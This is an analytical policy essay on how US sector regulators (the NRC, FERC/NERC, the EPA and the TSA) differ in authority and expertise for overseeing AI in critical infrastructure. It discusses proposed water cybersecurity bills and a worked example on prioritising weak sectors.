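# Uneven regulator capacity and the safety of AI in critical infrastructure

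## Who oversees AI in American critical infrastructure

In American law, critical infrastructure means systems whose loss would seriously harm security, the economy or public health, such as power plants, waterworks, pipelines and hospitals. Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) in these systems falls to the agencies that already deal with each industry, and no single federal body is responsible for all of it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would look at AI in a reactor, and the Environmental Protection Agency, together with the states, would look at AI in a water treatment plant. These agencies differ greatly in legal power, staff and technical knowledge. Do the weakest leave a dangerous gap, in which AI that runs physical equipment could fail unnoticed or come under attack?

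A weak agency matters little if the plants it oversees use no AI, or if they run it behind older safeguards that catch its mistakes, but it matters much more if they are adopting AI quickly and nobody outside them can notice.

### Sectors, plants and the equipment inside them

Federal policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, lists them in *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024): energy, water and wastewater, nuclear, dams, transportation (including pipelines), communications, information technology, chemicals, critical manufacturing, the defense industry, food and agriculture, health care, financial services, emergency services, government facilities and commercial facilities. An operator is the company, city or district that runs a plant,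 pipeline or network.

An operator has office computers for billing and email, and it has operational technology, meaning the computers and devices that monitor and move physical equipment. The main device in operational technology is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that opens valves or runs pumps according to a stored program. In a water plant, for example, a sensor measures the chlorine in the water and sends the reading to a PLC, which compares it with a target an engineer has entered and speeds up or slows down the dosing pump. The PLC repeats this all day. Staff watch the readings on a screen and can change the target.

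An AI control system adds a learned model, which gets its behavior from data. The model might forecast demand and the quality of the incoming water, then choose the chlorine target. In some plants the system would only advise, and a person would accept or reject each suggestion. In closed-loop control, the system reads the sensors and changes the settings without a person approving each change. Closed loops are old, and the PLC in the example already runs one, but now a model makes a choice that used to follow from a rule that one engineer wrote and another could read and check.

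It is hard to say how widely AI is used in critical infrastructure. According to GAO, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) counted more than 150 beneficial uses of AI in risk assessments that federal agencies wrote in early 2024. The agencies reported that their sectors had adopted AI mainly for functions that were already partly automated, and they expected more complex uses later. Those assessments are nearly three years old, which is a long time in this field. The uses also range from customer service to forecasting, so the total gives almost no indication of how many plants let a model operate equipment.

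### Who can bind whom

Each sector has at least one lead agency, which federal law calls a sector risk management agency. The role belongs to seven cabinet departments, including Energy, Transportation and Homeland Security, and to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings. A January 2021 statute requires each lead agency to assess the risks to its sector, offer specialized expertise and help operators manage those risks. The lead agency is the sector's everyday contact in the federal government, but the role does not by itself give it the power to issue orders to operators.

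That power comes from other laws and often belongs to another body. In electricity, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-funded nonprofit, drafts reliability and cybersecurity standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can make them binding on the companies that own and run the high-voltage grid. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every commercial reactor and can order its owner to change a practice or shut the plant. For pipelines, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) can issue binding security directives, while the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) writes and enforces the rules on safe operation. In drinking water, the EPA sets national quality standards, and nearly every state enforces them itself. On water cybersecurity, federal law requires little more than that systems serving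 over 3,300 people assess their own risks and certify to the EPA that they have done so.

Neither FERC nor the NRC is among the nine lead agencies. A sector's lead agency may therefore not be the one that can fine companies in it, and the two may have different specialists to call on.

A third kind of body, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, coordinates across all the sectors. It warns operators of threats, writes guidance and looks for risks that spread from one sector to another. It can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies about their own computers, but it has no general power to make rules for a private pipeline or a city water department.

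Nearly all of these powers predate any serious use of AI in plants, and they apply to the plant, its equipment or its product. They therefore cover an AI system that sets the speed of a pump only where an existing rule on equipment, security or staffing applies to it. These rules cover much of what an AI system could do in a reactor, where the license covers the design and operation of safety equipment in detail. In a small water system, a regulator may have no reason to ask about the software until the water violates a quality limit.

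### What an agency needs

Regulator capacity means what an agency needs to oversee a technology: legal authority, skilled staff, information, inspection and enforcement, and money.

If a utility lets a learned model control its pumps, the regulator needs the authority to ask about the model and to forbid reckless uses of it. It needs staff who can interpret the utility's test results and see what the tests left out. It also has to know that the utility is using the model, which can be hard, since most lead agencies told GAO that data on AI uses and risks in their sectors was lacking. It then has to inspect the utility and penalize it if it ignores the findings. Congress or a state legislature has to fund this work every year.

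CISA has staff who know operational technology and a view across every sector, but it cannot compel most operators to act on what it tells them. The TSA had nearly the opposite problem before 2021. It had legal power over pipeline security but only a handful of people working on pipelines, and it relied on voluntary guidelines.

Some of these shortages are harder to fix than others. An agency with money can hire contractors to make up for missing expertise, at least for a while, but missing authority usually takes an act of Congress. Comparing agencies only by budget or headcount, or only by their statutes, would not show this difference.

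### How the job came to rest with the sector agencies

In Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, President Biden directed the lead agencies to evaluate the risks of AI in their sectors and report to DHS within 90 days, and every year after that. CISA sent them a template and a set of risk categories covering attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and AI malfunctions caused by poor design or installation. The agencies filed 17 assessments by the deadline, one for each sector and one for elections, but GAO found that none fully covered the basics of a risk assessment.

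Biden's order also directed agencies with authority over infrastructure to work on making safety guidelines mandatory once DHS had written them. DHS published guidelines for owners and operators in April 2024, and in November it added a voluntary framework that divided responsibilities among cloud companies, AI developers, operators and others. Operators therefore received only advice, even under the administration more inclined to regulate. GovTech's *DHS Issues Guidance on Adopting AI in Critical Infrastructure* reports that Alejandro Mayorkas, then secretary of homeland security, hoped wide adoption of the framework would help delay or prevent premature regulation.

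President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and confirmed this to the House of Representatives two months later in a letter printed as *House Document 119-28* (2025). The second round of sector assessments was due at the end of January. Lead agencies still have a general duty under the 2021 statute to assess risks to their sectors, and they can include AI. But the revocation ended the order's requirement that all of them assess AI on a common schedule and with a common template.

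For the next year, the sector agencies kept the job mostly because nobody had given it to anyone else. The administration then endorsed this arrangement. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on March 20, advised Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and to rely instead on existing regulators "with subject matter expertise" and on industry-led standards.

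The lawyers Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) point out in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the framework's recommendations create no legal obligations and do not direct any agency to regulate. The four-page document matters because it states where the administration thinks oversight belongs.

The argument for relying on existing regulators depends on their expertise, and the framework does little to ensure they have it. The White House asked Congress to make sure that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand the most advanced models, but it made no such request for the regulators of water, pipelines or power. The policy has a problem wherever regulators lack expertise, even if, as a defender could fairly argue, agency staffing belongs in the annual budget rather than in a four-page list of principles.

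The framework also affects the states, whose role is largest in drinking water. The White House wants Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", and says that states should not unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. States could still enforce general laws and set rules for their own use of AI. On that reading, a state could still punish a water company for dosing chlorine badly, whether or not the company used AI. A state rule aimed specifically at AI in a private company's dosing system would be harder to defend. Many Americans get their water from city-owned utilities, and it is unclear whether those utilities' use of AI would count as the state's "own use". Trump had already issued an order in December 2025 that, according to Crossan and colleagues, set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

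Congress has not turned the recommendations into law. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but in early December Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, still described a federal standard as something the midterm elections "could bring". Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, so the March framework is a less reliable guide to what Congress will do than it was when it appeared.

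The president has acted on his own authority in the meantime, chiefly on cybersecurity. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, directed CISA to make it easier for operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities to get security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. It also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse, with CISA and the National Security Agency, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. AI developers may voluntarily give the government early access to their strongest models, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and the order states that it does not create mandatory licensing. These provisions treat AI as a means of attacking or defending computers, and nothing in the order covers uses such as a model that sets the pressure in a pipeline.

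In the autumn, the federal government increased coordination but set no new rules for operators. On September 29 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so newer federal documents may use that phrase for the same technology. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them. Days later, the president assigned a new task force to coordinate the federal effort, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). CISA has been absent from the public discussion of that group. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, that without the agency the task force could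 have trouble working with infrastructure operators. Their concern seems reasonable, since CISA is the only agency that routinely works in every sector.

*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a campaign to make AI its own critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency. This would help protect AI models and the data centers that run them, but the EPA and the states would presumably still oversee a model used inside a water plant.

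### Three views of what to do

Some people think existing agencies should keep overseeing AI in their sectors, alongside standards that industry writes, because the people who regulate reactors or pipelines know what a failure there looks like and a general AI office would not. Others want minimum requirements that every sector must meet, whichever agency enforces them, or a central AI authority that could do what the weaker agencies can't. A third group thinks the worst shortage of resources is inside the plants, especially the small ones, and would give operators money, staff and technical help before giving them more rules.

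There is little direct evidence for any of the three. Most of the incidents cited in this debate, including the best known, did not involve AI inside the plant. In that case, Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the East Coast, shut down in 2021 after criminals attacked its office computers. Such incidents show how agencies and operators handle problems in ordinary computer systems, but applying their lessons to AI requires further argument.

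## The case for existing agencies and industry-written standards

People who want existing agencies to oversee AI see an AI fault in a plant as one more plant hazard, which the people who know the plant should judge. Suppose a learned model in a water plant misjudges muddy river water after a storm and lets the chlorine fall too low. A water engineer can work out whether the water is still safe, whom to warn and how to run the pumps by hand in the meantime, but an expert in machine learning usually can't.

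Supporters of this view want somewhat different things, and some mainly want light regulation. In *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, endorses the White House's preference for existing regulators and asks Congress to act on it. R Street worries most about a "patchwork" of state AI laws and a 291-page bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that it calls "regulate-first". It assumes that existing regulators have the expertise they need, and it offers no evidence about any particular sector.

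Water utilities, by contrast, are asking for binding rules. After attacks on several water systems, the American Water Works Association (AWWA), a professional body with about 50,000 members, wrote to congressional leaders in August 2026. It asked them to consider minimum cybersecurity requirements for the sector, among other measures. AWWA (2026) wants water and cybersecurity experts to help develop any regulation, and wants the rules to account for how much water systems vary in size and complexity. It cares who writes the rules, but does not object to a new organization doing so if that organization has expertise in water systems.

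### Rules that apply whatever caused the failure

Many safety rules already cover AI without mentioning it, because they specify a result. A plant that treats river or lake water breaks federal rules if the water it sends out has less than 0.2 milligrams of disinfectant per liter for more than four hours, whether the cause is a stuck valve, a careless operator or a badly trained model. On the high-voltage grid, a company that exceeds one of the most critical operating limits has at most 30 minutes to get back within it, whatever software it uses.

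Such rules also stay usable when terminology changes. When Trump renamed AI "super intelligence" in September, the NRC had to start revising its web pages, including the one now titled *Super Intelligence*, but the chlorine rule needed no edits.

On this view, a separate AI regulator would duplicate work. It would have to hire its own water, reactor and pipeline engineers or borrow them from existing agencies. Operators could also receive contradictory orders. If a model used in a reactor had a security flaw, the AI regulator might order the owner to replace it at once, while the nuclear regulator might forbid any change until the owner had analyzed the new version. The new regulator would also start without the older agencies' records of what has gone wrong in each kind of plant, which take years to compile.

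Rules on results take effect late. If a model recommends a dangerous dose on ten nights and the operator rejects it every time, the plant has exceeded no limit and the regulator hears nothing. On the eleventh night, a tired operator might click "accept". Where one failure could be catastrophic, regulators therefore review equipment before anyone uses it, which takes much more expertise than testing the water afterward.

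### What expertise has done for nuclear power

The NRC does this kind of advance review, and it has done more to prepare for AI than most regulators of physical plants. It examines AI tools within the activities it already regulates and, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About AI*, does not regulate AI "as a standalone technology". An owner may change the plant without the NRC's approval only if its engineers can show, among other things, that the change would not raise the chance of an accident more than minimally and could not make safety equipment malfunction with results that nobody has analyzed. A model that sorted maintenance paperwork would easily meet these conditions, but one that controlled a safety pump almost certainly would not, so the NRC would review it before the owner switched it on.

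The agency started preparing for such requests early. The NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* reports that its first public AI workshop, in June 2021, included lectures on basic machine learning theory. Two years later the agency issued a strategy for fiscal years 2023 to 2027. Nuclear News' *NRC issues strategic plan for reviewing AI in nuclear applications* (2023) reported that the agency expected license applications involving AI within a few years and wanted its staff ready to review them. The strategy included a tentative scale of autonomy, based on how people and the AI system share the work. Regulators need a scale like this because an AI system in closed-loop control deserves closer scrutiny than one that advises an operator.

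In June 2023 the NRC also began checking whether its own rules would work for AI. It reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and reported in October 2024 that the existing framework was "generally sufficient", though clearer guidance might help in some specific areas. Matt Dennis, the NRC data scientist who has led much of this work, called the regulations "fairly flexible enough" in Nextgov/FCW's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). The agency was still considering more concise requirements for AI.

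These findings support the case for existing agencies, since a reactor has the same hazards with a learned model as without one, and decades of rules already address them. But the NRC did not do all the work itself. The Southwest Research Institute, a contract research organization in Texas, wrote the gap review, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Other agencies could also hire contractors, but each would still need someone on staff who could judge the quality of the review.

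The NRC then tried its approach on machine-learning condition monitoring, in which a model looks for early signs that equipment is wearing out. Dennis and researchers from Argonne and Sandia national laboratories worked through a preliminary safety analysis, presenting the project in September 2025 and a draft report in March 2026. Plant knowledge matters here because a model's average accuracy is a poor guide to safety. Someone has to know what function the plant would lose if the model missed a failing pump, and whether a second pump would take over.

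In September 2024 the NRC published a set of principles for AI with the nuclear regulators of Canada and the United Kingdom, which also leaves AI mainly to its sector regulators. The 27-page paper, as summarized by Nuclear Engineering International, discusses how to manage AI based on its autonomy and the consequences of its failure, how people will work with it, and how to fit it into existing plants. The paper states that it should not be treated as requirements or guidance, and that any future rules would go through each agency's normal process (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024).

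More than two years later, the NRC still has not gone much beyond principles. At a September 2025 workshop, Dennis (2025) presented a working group's recommendations on AI guidance in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*. In November 2026 the NRC was still describing updates to its guidance as "potential". Much of its recent work concerns its own use of AI. Its September 2025 strategic plan gives examples such as reviewing applications to raise a reactor's power, preparing inspections and summarizing meetings. A newer project with France and Germany is about software that helps regulators read event reports.

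A defender could reply that a review that found few gaps should not lead to many new rules. For reactors, I think that is mostly right, because the license already gives the NRC a say before a risky system is put into use. The NRC will face a harder test when an owner asks to let a model control safety equipment and its staff have to decide what evidence would be enough.

Nuclear power is also an unusually favorable case. The United States has fewer than 100 commercial reactors. The NRC stations inspectors full time at every site and recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates. Nobody could oversee tens of thousands of water systems that way. The NRC's record shows what an expert regulator can do with AI, but it is not evidence that the EPA and the TSA have the same expertise.

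### How the electricity industry writes binding rules

Regulators can also get expertise from the companies, as they do in electricity. In August 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It started in Ohio, where a software fault had silenced the alarms in a utility's control room, so the operators did not realize that their lines were failing. AI played no part, but the blackout is a clear example of automation failing unnoticed. The industry's reliability rules were voluntary then. In 2005 Congress made such rules binding but left an industry organization to write them.

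NERC writes the standards, and FERC decides whether they take effect. A new standard usually begins when someone, often FERC, asks NERC to deal with a problem. A team of engineers, mostly from the industry, writes a draft and posts it for comment. Companies and other interested groups then vote. The draft needs a two-thirds majority, weighted so that the largest group of companies can't simply outvote the others. After a final ballot, NERC's board, whose members are independent of the companies, adopts the standard and files it with FERC.

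The commissioners can approve the standard or send it back. They must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, and they can order NERC to address a particular problem, but they can't write the standard themselves.

Six regional bodies check compliance on NERC's behalf. They audit companies on a schedule, and companies also report their own violations, partly because this tends to reduce the penalty. Fines can exceed $1 million per day for each violation. In 2019 one group of companies settled 127 violations of the cybersecurity standards for $10 million. FERC can review the penalties, so the government has a check on enforcement as well as on the text of the standards.

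These cybersecurity standards, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, are the part of the system that water utilities want to copy. A company first lists the computer systems that could affect the high-voltage grid and sorts them by how much harm their loss or misuse could do. It must then control who can access them, fix known flaws, watch for intrusions and record how each system is configured. The company must also authorize any change to that configuration and, for the more important systems, check that the change has not weakened security.

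### What the grid's standards do about AI

NERC has written about AI in grid operations but does not appear to have a binding standard on it. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, NERC's response to an Energy Department request under Biden's AI order, focused on how AI could make the grid more reliable.

The regional bodies have paid more attention to the risks. Dziho (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for the Texas body, noted that the body's own assessment ranks AI as a "moderate" risk, partly because of bad data, algorithmic errors and cybersecurity weaknesses. Dziho recommended that people review what a model suggests and that companies fit AI into the existing NERC and CIP frameworks. The real uses in the presentation include forecasting demand, inspecting lines with drones and estimating how much power a line can carry in current weather.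 All of these inform people who then make decisions, and Dziho's diagram of a working model shows an operator reviewing each result.

Dziho also built a small model to show how such tools work. It sorted points in a simulated local network into those at risk of voltage problems and those operating normally. It was right 84 percent of the time but missed 5 of the 21 points that were at risk. For a grid operator, those misses matter far more than the two false alarms, and a reviewer who looked only at overall accuracy would not see them. The model was a teaching example that no utility uses, but it illustrates why grid engineers want people who know the grid to set the tests.

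Existing standards restrict some uses of AI. NERC requires certified operators in the control rooms that run the high-voltage grid, so a company could not simply replace them with a model. If an AI tool runs on a computer that the CIP standards cover, the usual rules on access and security apply to that computer.

The standards apply less well to the model's behavior. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a blog post by a consultancy that advises utilities on these standards, describes how a vendor can update a model so that it gives operators different recommendations, without altering anything in the configuration record that the standards require. The utility's process for approving changes may then miss the update. A vendor can also switch on a new feature in a product that the utility approved two years earlier, or an employee can connect an approved tool to new data.

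Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy, sells help with compliance, so it has a reason to stress the difficulties. But the mechanism is plausible, and it affects the more closely regulated part of a sector with relatively mature rules. Ampyx Cyber recommends that utilities use the people and controls they already have, starting with a list of every AI tool, what it connects to and who uses it. This supports extending existing standards, though someone would still have to extend them.

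States oversee the local power lines that NERC's standards mostly do not cover, and one state, New York, has begun to examine the use of AI there without needing a new AI agency. Its regulators audited utilities' use of the technology and warned of risks from a "growing dependency", Utility Dive reported in September 2026.

### Copying the electricity model for water

A bill before the U.S. Congress, *H.R. 2594* (2025), would set up a similar arrangement for water. Representative Rick Crawford of Arkansas introduced it in April 2025. It would create a Water Risk and Resilience Organization outside the government to write cybersecurity requirements, and the EPA would have roughly the role that FERC has in electricity. The requirements would apply to drinking water and wastewater systems that serve at least 3,300 people.

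The EPA would have 270 days to issue rules for choosing the organization, and could certify only one. That organization would then draft each requirement and a schedule for putting it into effect, and file both with the EPA. If the EPA objected, it would have to return the draft within 90 days with specific recommendations. The organization could accept these, withdraw the draft or explain why it disagreed. If it disagreed, the EPA could approve the draft after all or invite the organization to negotiate. The EPA could also order the organization to propose a requirement on a neglected problem.

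Utilities would confirm each year that they were complying, and the organization or a contractor would assess each utility at least once every five years. Fines could reach $25,000 a day and would fund the organization's training and other work. The bill authorizes $10 million to start the organization, which would later collect dues.

AWWA's August letter asked Congress to consider the bill, and several water associations support the general approach, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026), a briefing by Congress's policy researchers. But the bill was still in committee in August 2026, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup's *H.R. 2594 (119th)*. Another tracker, LegiPlex's *Us Congress House Bill HB2594*, lists an earlier version, H.R. 7922, from the previous Congress. The current bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in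 January unless both chambers pass it first. If it lapses, a sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

The bill addresses attacks on AI but mostly leaves out AI that fails by itself, a limitation its supporters rarely discuss. It defines a cybersecurity incident as a "malicious act or suspicious event" that disrupts, or attempts to disrupt, a utility's electronic devices and networks. The new organization could therefore require utilities to protect an AI control system from hackers, but it is much less clear that it could require them to test whether the system doses chlorine correctly when nobody is attacking it. The bill also bars the organization and the EPA from issuing binding cybersecurity requirements beyond those it describes. Congress could widen its definition of an incident with a few words.

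### Grids connect and water systems mostly don't

The Congressional Research Service raises a more basic doubt about applying the electricity sector's model to water. Local power lines connect to a larger transmission network, which NERC's standards protect, and an attack on that network could affect several states. Water systems generally do not connect to one another, so a failure in one usually affects only the community it serves.

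The argument for a national water body modeled on NERC, which sets reliability standards for the power grid, has two weaknesses. Power companies have a selfish reason to want strict rules for their neighbors, because a neighbor's mistake can black out their own customers, as it did in 2003. A water utility has much less reason to care how the next town runs its pumps. NERC's standards also generally exclude local distribution lines, which states oversee and which resemble a city water system more than the transmission grid does. The comparison with electricity might therefore support having states write the water rules too.

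The Congressional Research Service notes that some water systems serve millions of people, so contamination in just one could do great harm. Local harm is a weaker reason for federal rules than harm that crosses state lines, but Congress has accepted it before. The federal limits on contaminants in drinking water, for example, mostly protect people from contamination in their own town's supply.

I think a better reply is that water systems can have the same weaknesses even if no pipes connect them. If hundreds of utilities buy the same controller or AI dosing product, one flaw affects all of them. In July 2026, there were reports of cyberattacks on water systems in at least seven states. The attacks show that unconnected systems can have trouble in many places within a month, though they do not by themselves prove a common flaw. The Congressional Research Service does not describe any of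 them as involving AI inside a plant. AI could link the systems more closely, since a vendor's update to a shared model may change how it behaves for every customer at once.

Size is another difference. The Congressional Research Service counts nearly 49,500 community water systems in the country, 81 percent of which serve 3,300 people or fewer. The bill would exclude nearly all of these small systems, which together supply only about 7 percent of customers. A new organization with $10 million would still be responsible for more than 9,000 drinking water systems, plus the wastewater plants. It may be able to manage only annual statements from the utilities and an assessment every five years, and a vendor could replace a model many times between assessments.

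### Slow standards and fast software

Standards that need votes, board approval and federal review take time. In July 2016 FERC ordered NERC to write a standard on the security of equipment and software that utilities buy from vendors, and companies did not have to comply until October 2020. A learned model could go through several generations in four years, so a standard that specified how to test it might be out of date by the time it took effect.

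NERC has recently moved faster in a case that concerns AI only as a consumer of electricity. Large data centers can switch to their own backup power all at once, which leaves the grid with a sudden surplus. On July 16, 2026, FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for such sites (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The draft had passed its final industry ballot by mid-October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, about four months after the order (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

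Four months is quick for any regulator, but the danger had been evident since at least July 2024, when data centers in northern Virginia that were drawing about 1,500 megawatts dropped off the grid together after a fault on a power line. More than two years passed before NERC filed its proposal, and FERC still has to approve it. *Bringing a Power Plant's Worth of Load Onto the Grid* (POWER Magazine, 2026) argued in September that data centers were connecting faster than the reliability rules were designed to handle. The process seems to go quickly once something has visibly gone wrong and FERC has set a deadline, but neither has happened yet with AI in control rooms.

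Supporters reasonably answer that a good standard should not depend on the details of a model. A rule could still apply after many generations of AI if it required a utility to test any change to control software before using it, keep a manual fallback and record what the system did. Congress is not obviously quicker, as it has had a version of the water bill since 2024 and has not voted on it.

For water, though, the process would be slow to start. Even if the bill passed early in 2027, the first binding requirement would be unlikely to take effect before 2029. The EPA would need most of a year to write its rules, and then it would have to certify an organization, which would hire staff, draft requirements and wait for approval. Utilities would then get a "reasonable" period to comply.

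### Companies voting on their own rules

Industry experts know what works in a plant, but also what would cost their employers money. A utility has an interest in weak rules, or in rules that describe what it already does. Electricity companies vote on draft standards, so a standard that most of them dislike may fail or be weakened.

The data center standards show how hard it is to tell influence from expertise. While the draft was under discussion, NERC raised the size at which a site would have to register, as Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* described in August. The version that passed the final ballot applies to sites of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or higher. A higher threshold pleases the owners of smaller sites, but it may also be sound engineering, since smaller sites affect the grid less. An outsider would need to know a good deal about power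 systems to judge which reason mattered more.

Electricity has some protection against this. NERC's board is independent of the companies, and it can act when a ballot fails to produce a standard that FERC has ordered. It used that power in August 2024, after companies had rejected a draft on how solar, wind and battery plants must behave during grid disturbances. FERC also has engineers who can recognize a weak standard, and it can send one back.

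The water bill has similar protections. The organization would have to be independent of utilities, choose its directors from a balanced range of interests, and give the public notice and a chance to comment. But the EPA would have less power over standards than FERC does. FERC gives "due weight" to NERC's expertise, but may approve a standard only if it is in the public interest. The EPA would have to approve any requirement it found "just, reasonable, and not unduly discriminatory or preferential", a test that does not mention the public interest, and would have to "defer" to the organization on technical content. The organization's annual reports would also contain only combined or anonymous findings, so they would not show the EPA which utilities were doing badly.

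The anonymity has a decent reason behind it, since the Congressional Research Service warns that a collection of water systems' vulnerabilities would itself be a target for attackers. Deference also makes some sense if the EPA knows less about control systems than the people drafting the rules. According to the same briefing, some people doubt whether the EPA or the states, which understand water systems, know enough about cybersecurity to develop or oversee standards.

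That doubt is a problem for the whole approach, because an agency that lets the industry draft the rules still needs someone who can recognize a bad draft. At a House hearing in May, Representative Gabe Amo of Rhode Island, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, described the EPA as understaffed and short of resources for the water sector's cybersecurity problems, according to Water Online's *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing On Water Sector Cybersecurity* (2026). If Amo is right, Congress would need to pay for specialists at the EPA as well as for the new organization, but the bill funds only the organization.

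## The case for common minimum requirements or a central AI authority

A reactor owner has to convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before using a machine-learning model to run a safety pump, while the manager of a small water plant may not have to convince anyone before using one to run the chlorine pump. Some people think this difference is itself the danger and want common minimum requirements for every sector. Others want a national AI authority.

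Part of the case for common requirements is that better defenses in one sector may just send ransom-seeking criminals to another. They often scan the internet for exposed equipment without caring much whether it belongs to a pipeline or a sewage plant. The argument is weaker for a hostile government that wants to black out a city, because breaking into a rural water plant won't do that. Accidental faults can start in any sector, but they last longer where nobody outside the plant checks the equipment.

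Sectors also buy from the same suppliers. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines canceled flights, hospitals postponed operations and some emergency call centers lost their systems. The update didn't involve AI control systems, but a vendor that sold one such system to water plants, chemical works and food factories could cause similar trouble. A water utility might report a bad update to the EPA while the regulators of chemical works and food factories knew nothing about it. CISA tracks security flaws across sectors, but no agency is clearly responsible for doing the same for AI models that make bad decisions.

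Another argument for centralizing is that AI specialists are hard for the government to hire. The ordinary federal pay scale stops a little under $200,000 a year, and AI companies pay far more. If only a few specialists will work for the government, it may make sense to put them in one team that every agency can call on, though it is less clear that central teams have managed this in practice.

These reasons could lead to different laws. Congress could give the weaker agencies powers and funding closer to those of the stronger ones, or create a national body with authority over AI itself.

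### How much one weak sector matters

An example with invented numbers shows when a weak sector should come first. Suppose a country has ten sectors. Nine have a 1 percent chance of a serious AI failure in any year, and the tenth, which has a weak regulator, has a 10 percent chance. Suppose also that the failures are independent, so a failure in one sector does not change the chance of a failure in another.

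The chance that all ten sectors get through the year without a serious failure is 0.99⁹ × 0.90, or about 82.2 percent, which leaves a 17.8 percent chance of at least one. Halving the risk in the weak sector lowers that chance to 13.2 percent, while halving it in all nine other sectors lowers it only to 14.0 percent. One program in the weak sector therefore reduces the overall risk slightly more than nine programs elsewhere.

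But this counts every failure as equally bad. Suppose instead that a failure in a strong sector does ten units of damage and one in the weak sector does one unit, as could easily be true of a reactor accident and a water plant failure. The expected harm each year is then 9 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.9 units from the strong sectors plus 0.10 × 1 = 0.1 units from the weak one, for a total of 1.0.

| | Chance of at least one failure | Expected harm if strong-sector failures are ten times worse |
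|---|---|---|
| No change | 17.8% | 1.0 |
| Halve the weak sector's risk | 13.2% | 0.95 |
| Halve the risk in the other nine | 14.0% | 0.55 |

The ranking reverses well before the damage is ten times as great. Improving the nine strong sectors prevents more harm once a failure in one of them is about 11 percent worse than a failure in the weak sector.

With tenfold damage, halving the risk in any single strong sector lowers the expected harm by 0.05, as much as halving it in the weak sector. But a dollar probably still reduces expected harm more in the weak sector if operators there have not yet taken cheap precautions, such as replacing default passwords or practicing manual operation.

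The result also depends on the assumption that sectors fail independently. If every failure in the nine strong sectors came from a single product that the weak sector also used, the chance of at least one failure in a year would drop to 10 percent, but all ten sectors would fail together about one year in a hundred. The expected harm would stay at 1.0 if the damage simply added up, but ten failures at once would probably be much worse than ten spread over many years, because repair crews and spare parts would run short. Shared products are therefore a better argument for some central oversight than the weakness of any one sector.

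If attackers respond to better defenses in the weakest sector by moving to the next weakest, some of the risk that Congress thought it had removed will reappear there. This favors setting minimum requirements for every sector over fixing only the weakest.

### Giving a weak agency more power

Water is an obvious candidate for stronger federal powers, since the EPA leads the sector but has little legal authority over its cybersecurity. A Senate bill from Senator Adam Schiff of California, the *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026*, would change that. His office's *Summary of Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026* describes protecting the sector as a job that the EPA "is statutorily tasked with but lacks the necessary authorities to carry out". The copy of the bill on Schiff's website still has blanks for its number and committee. Like Representative Crawford's water bill, the bill will lapse in January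 unless Congress passes it first.

Crawford's bill would leave the drafting to an independent organization, while Schiff would have the EPA write binding "baseline cybersecurity standards" with CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. An advisory committee would review the drafts. It would have to include cybersecurity experts and people from water systems of various sizes, water associations and at least one company that sells security services to utilities.

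Each year officials would inspect a representative sample of water systems, chosen with risk in mind. They would check each system's operational technology, and any office computers connected to it, against the standards. If a utility failed to fix a violation, they could use the enforcement powers in existing water law. The inspections could catch problems that a utility's own annual statement would miss.

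The bill does not set the size of the sample. The country has roughly 150,000 public water systems, a legal category that includes schools and campgrounds with their own wells. Inspecting 1 percent of them would take about 1,500 visits a year, and if officials chose systems purely at random, each could expect a visit once a century. Inspectors would presumably visit large city systems more often.

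The EPA would enforce the standards unless it approved a state's application to do so. It would have 180 days to decide, and could approve the application only if the state had rules at least as strict as the federal ones, the power to penalize violations, safeguards for utilities' confidential information, and enough qualified staff to do the assessments. It could resume enforcement if the state later stopped meeting these conditions. Laws rarely make a regulator's power conditional on its capacity, as this bill would for states. But the bill applies no such test to the EPA, which would have to enforce the standards in every state that lacked the staff, even if it lacked enough staff itself.

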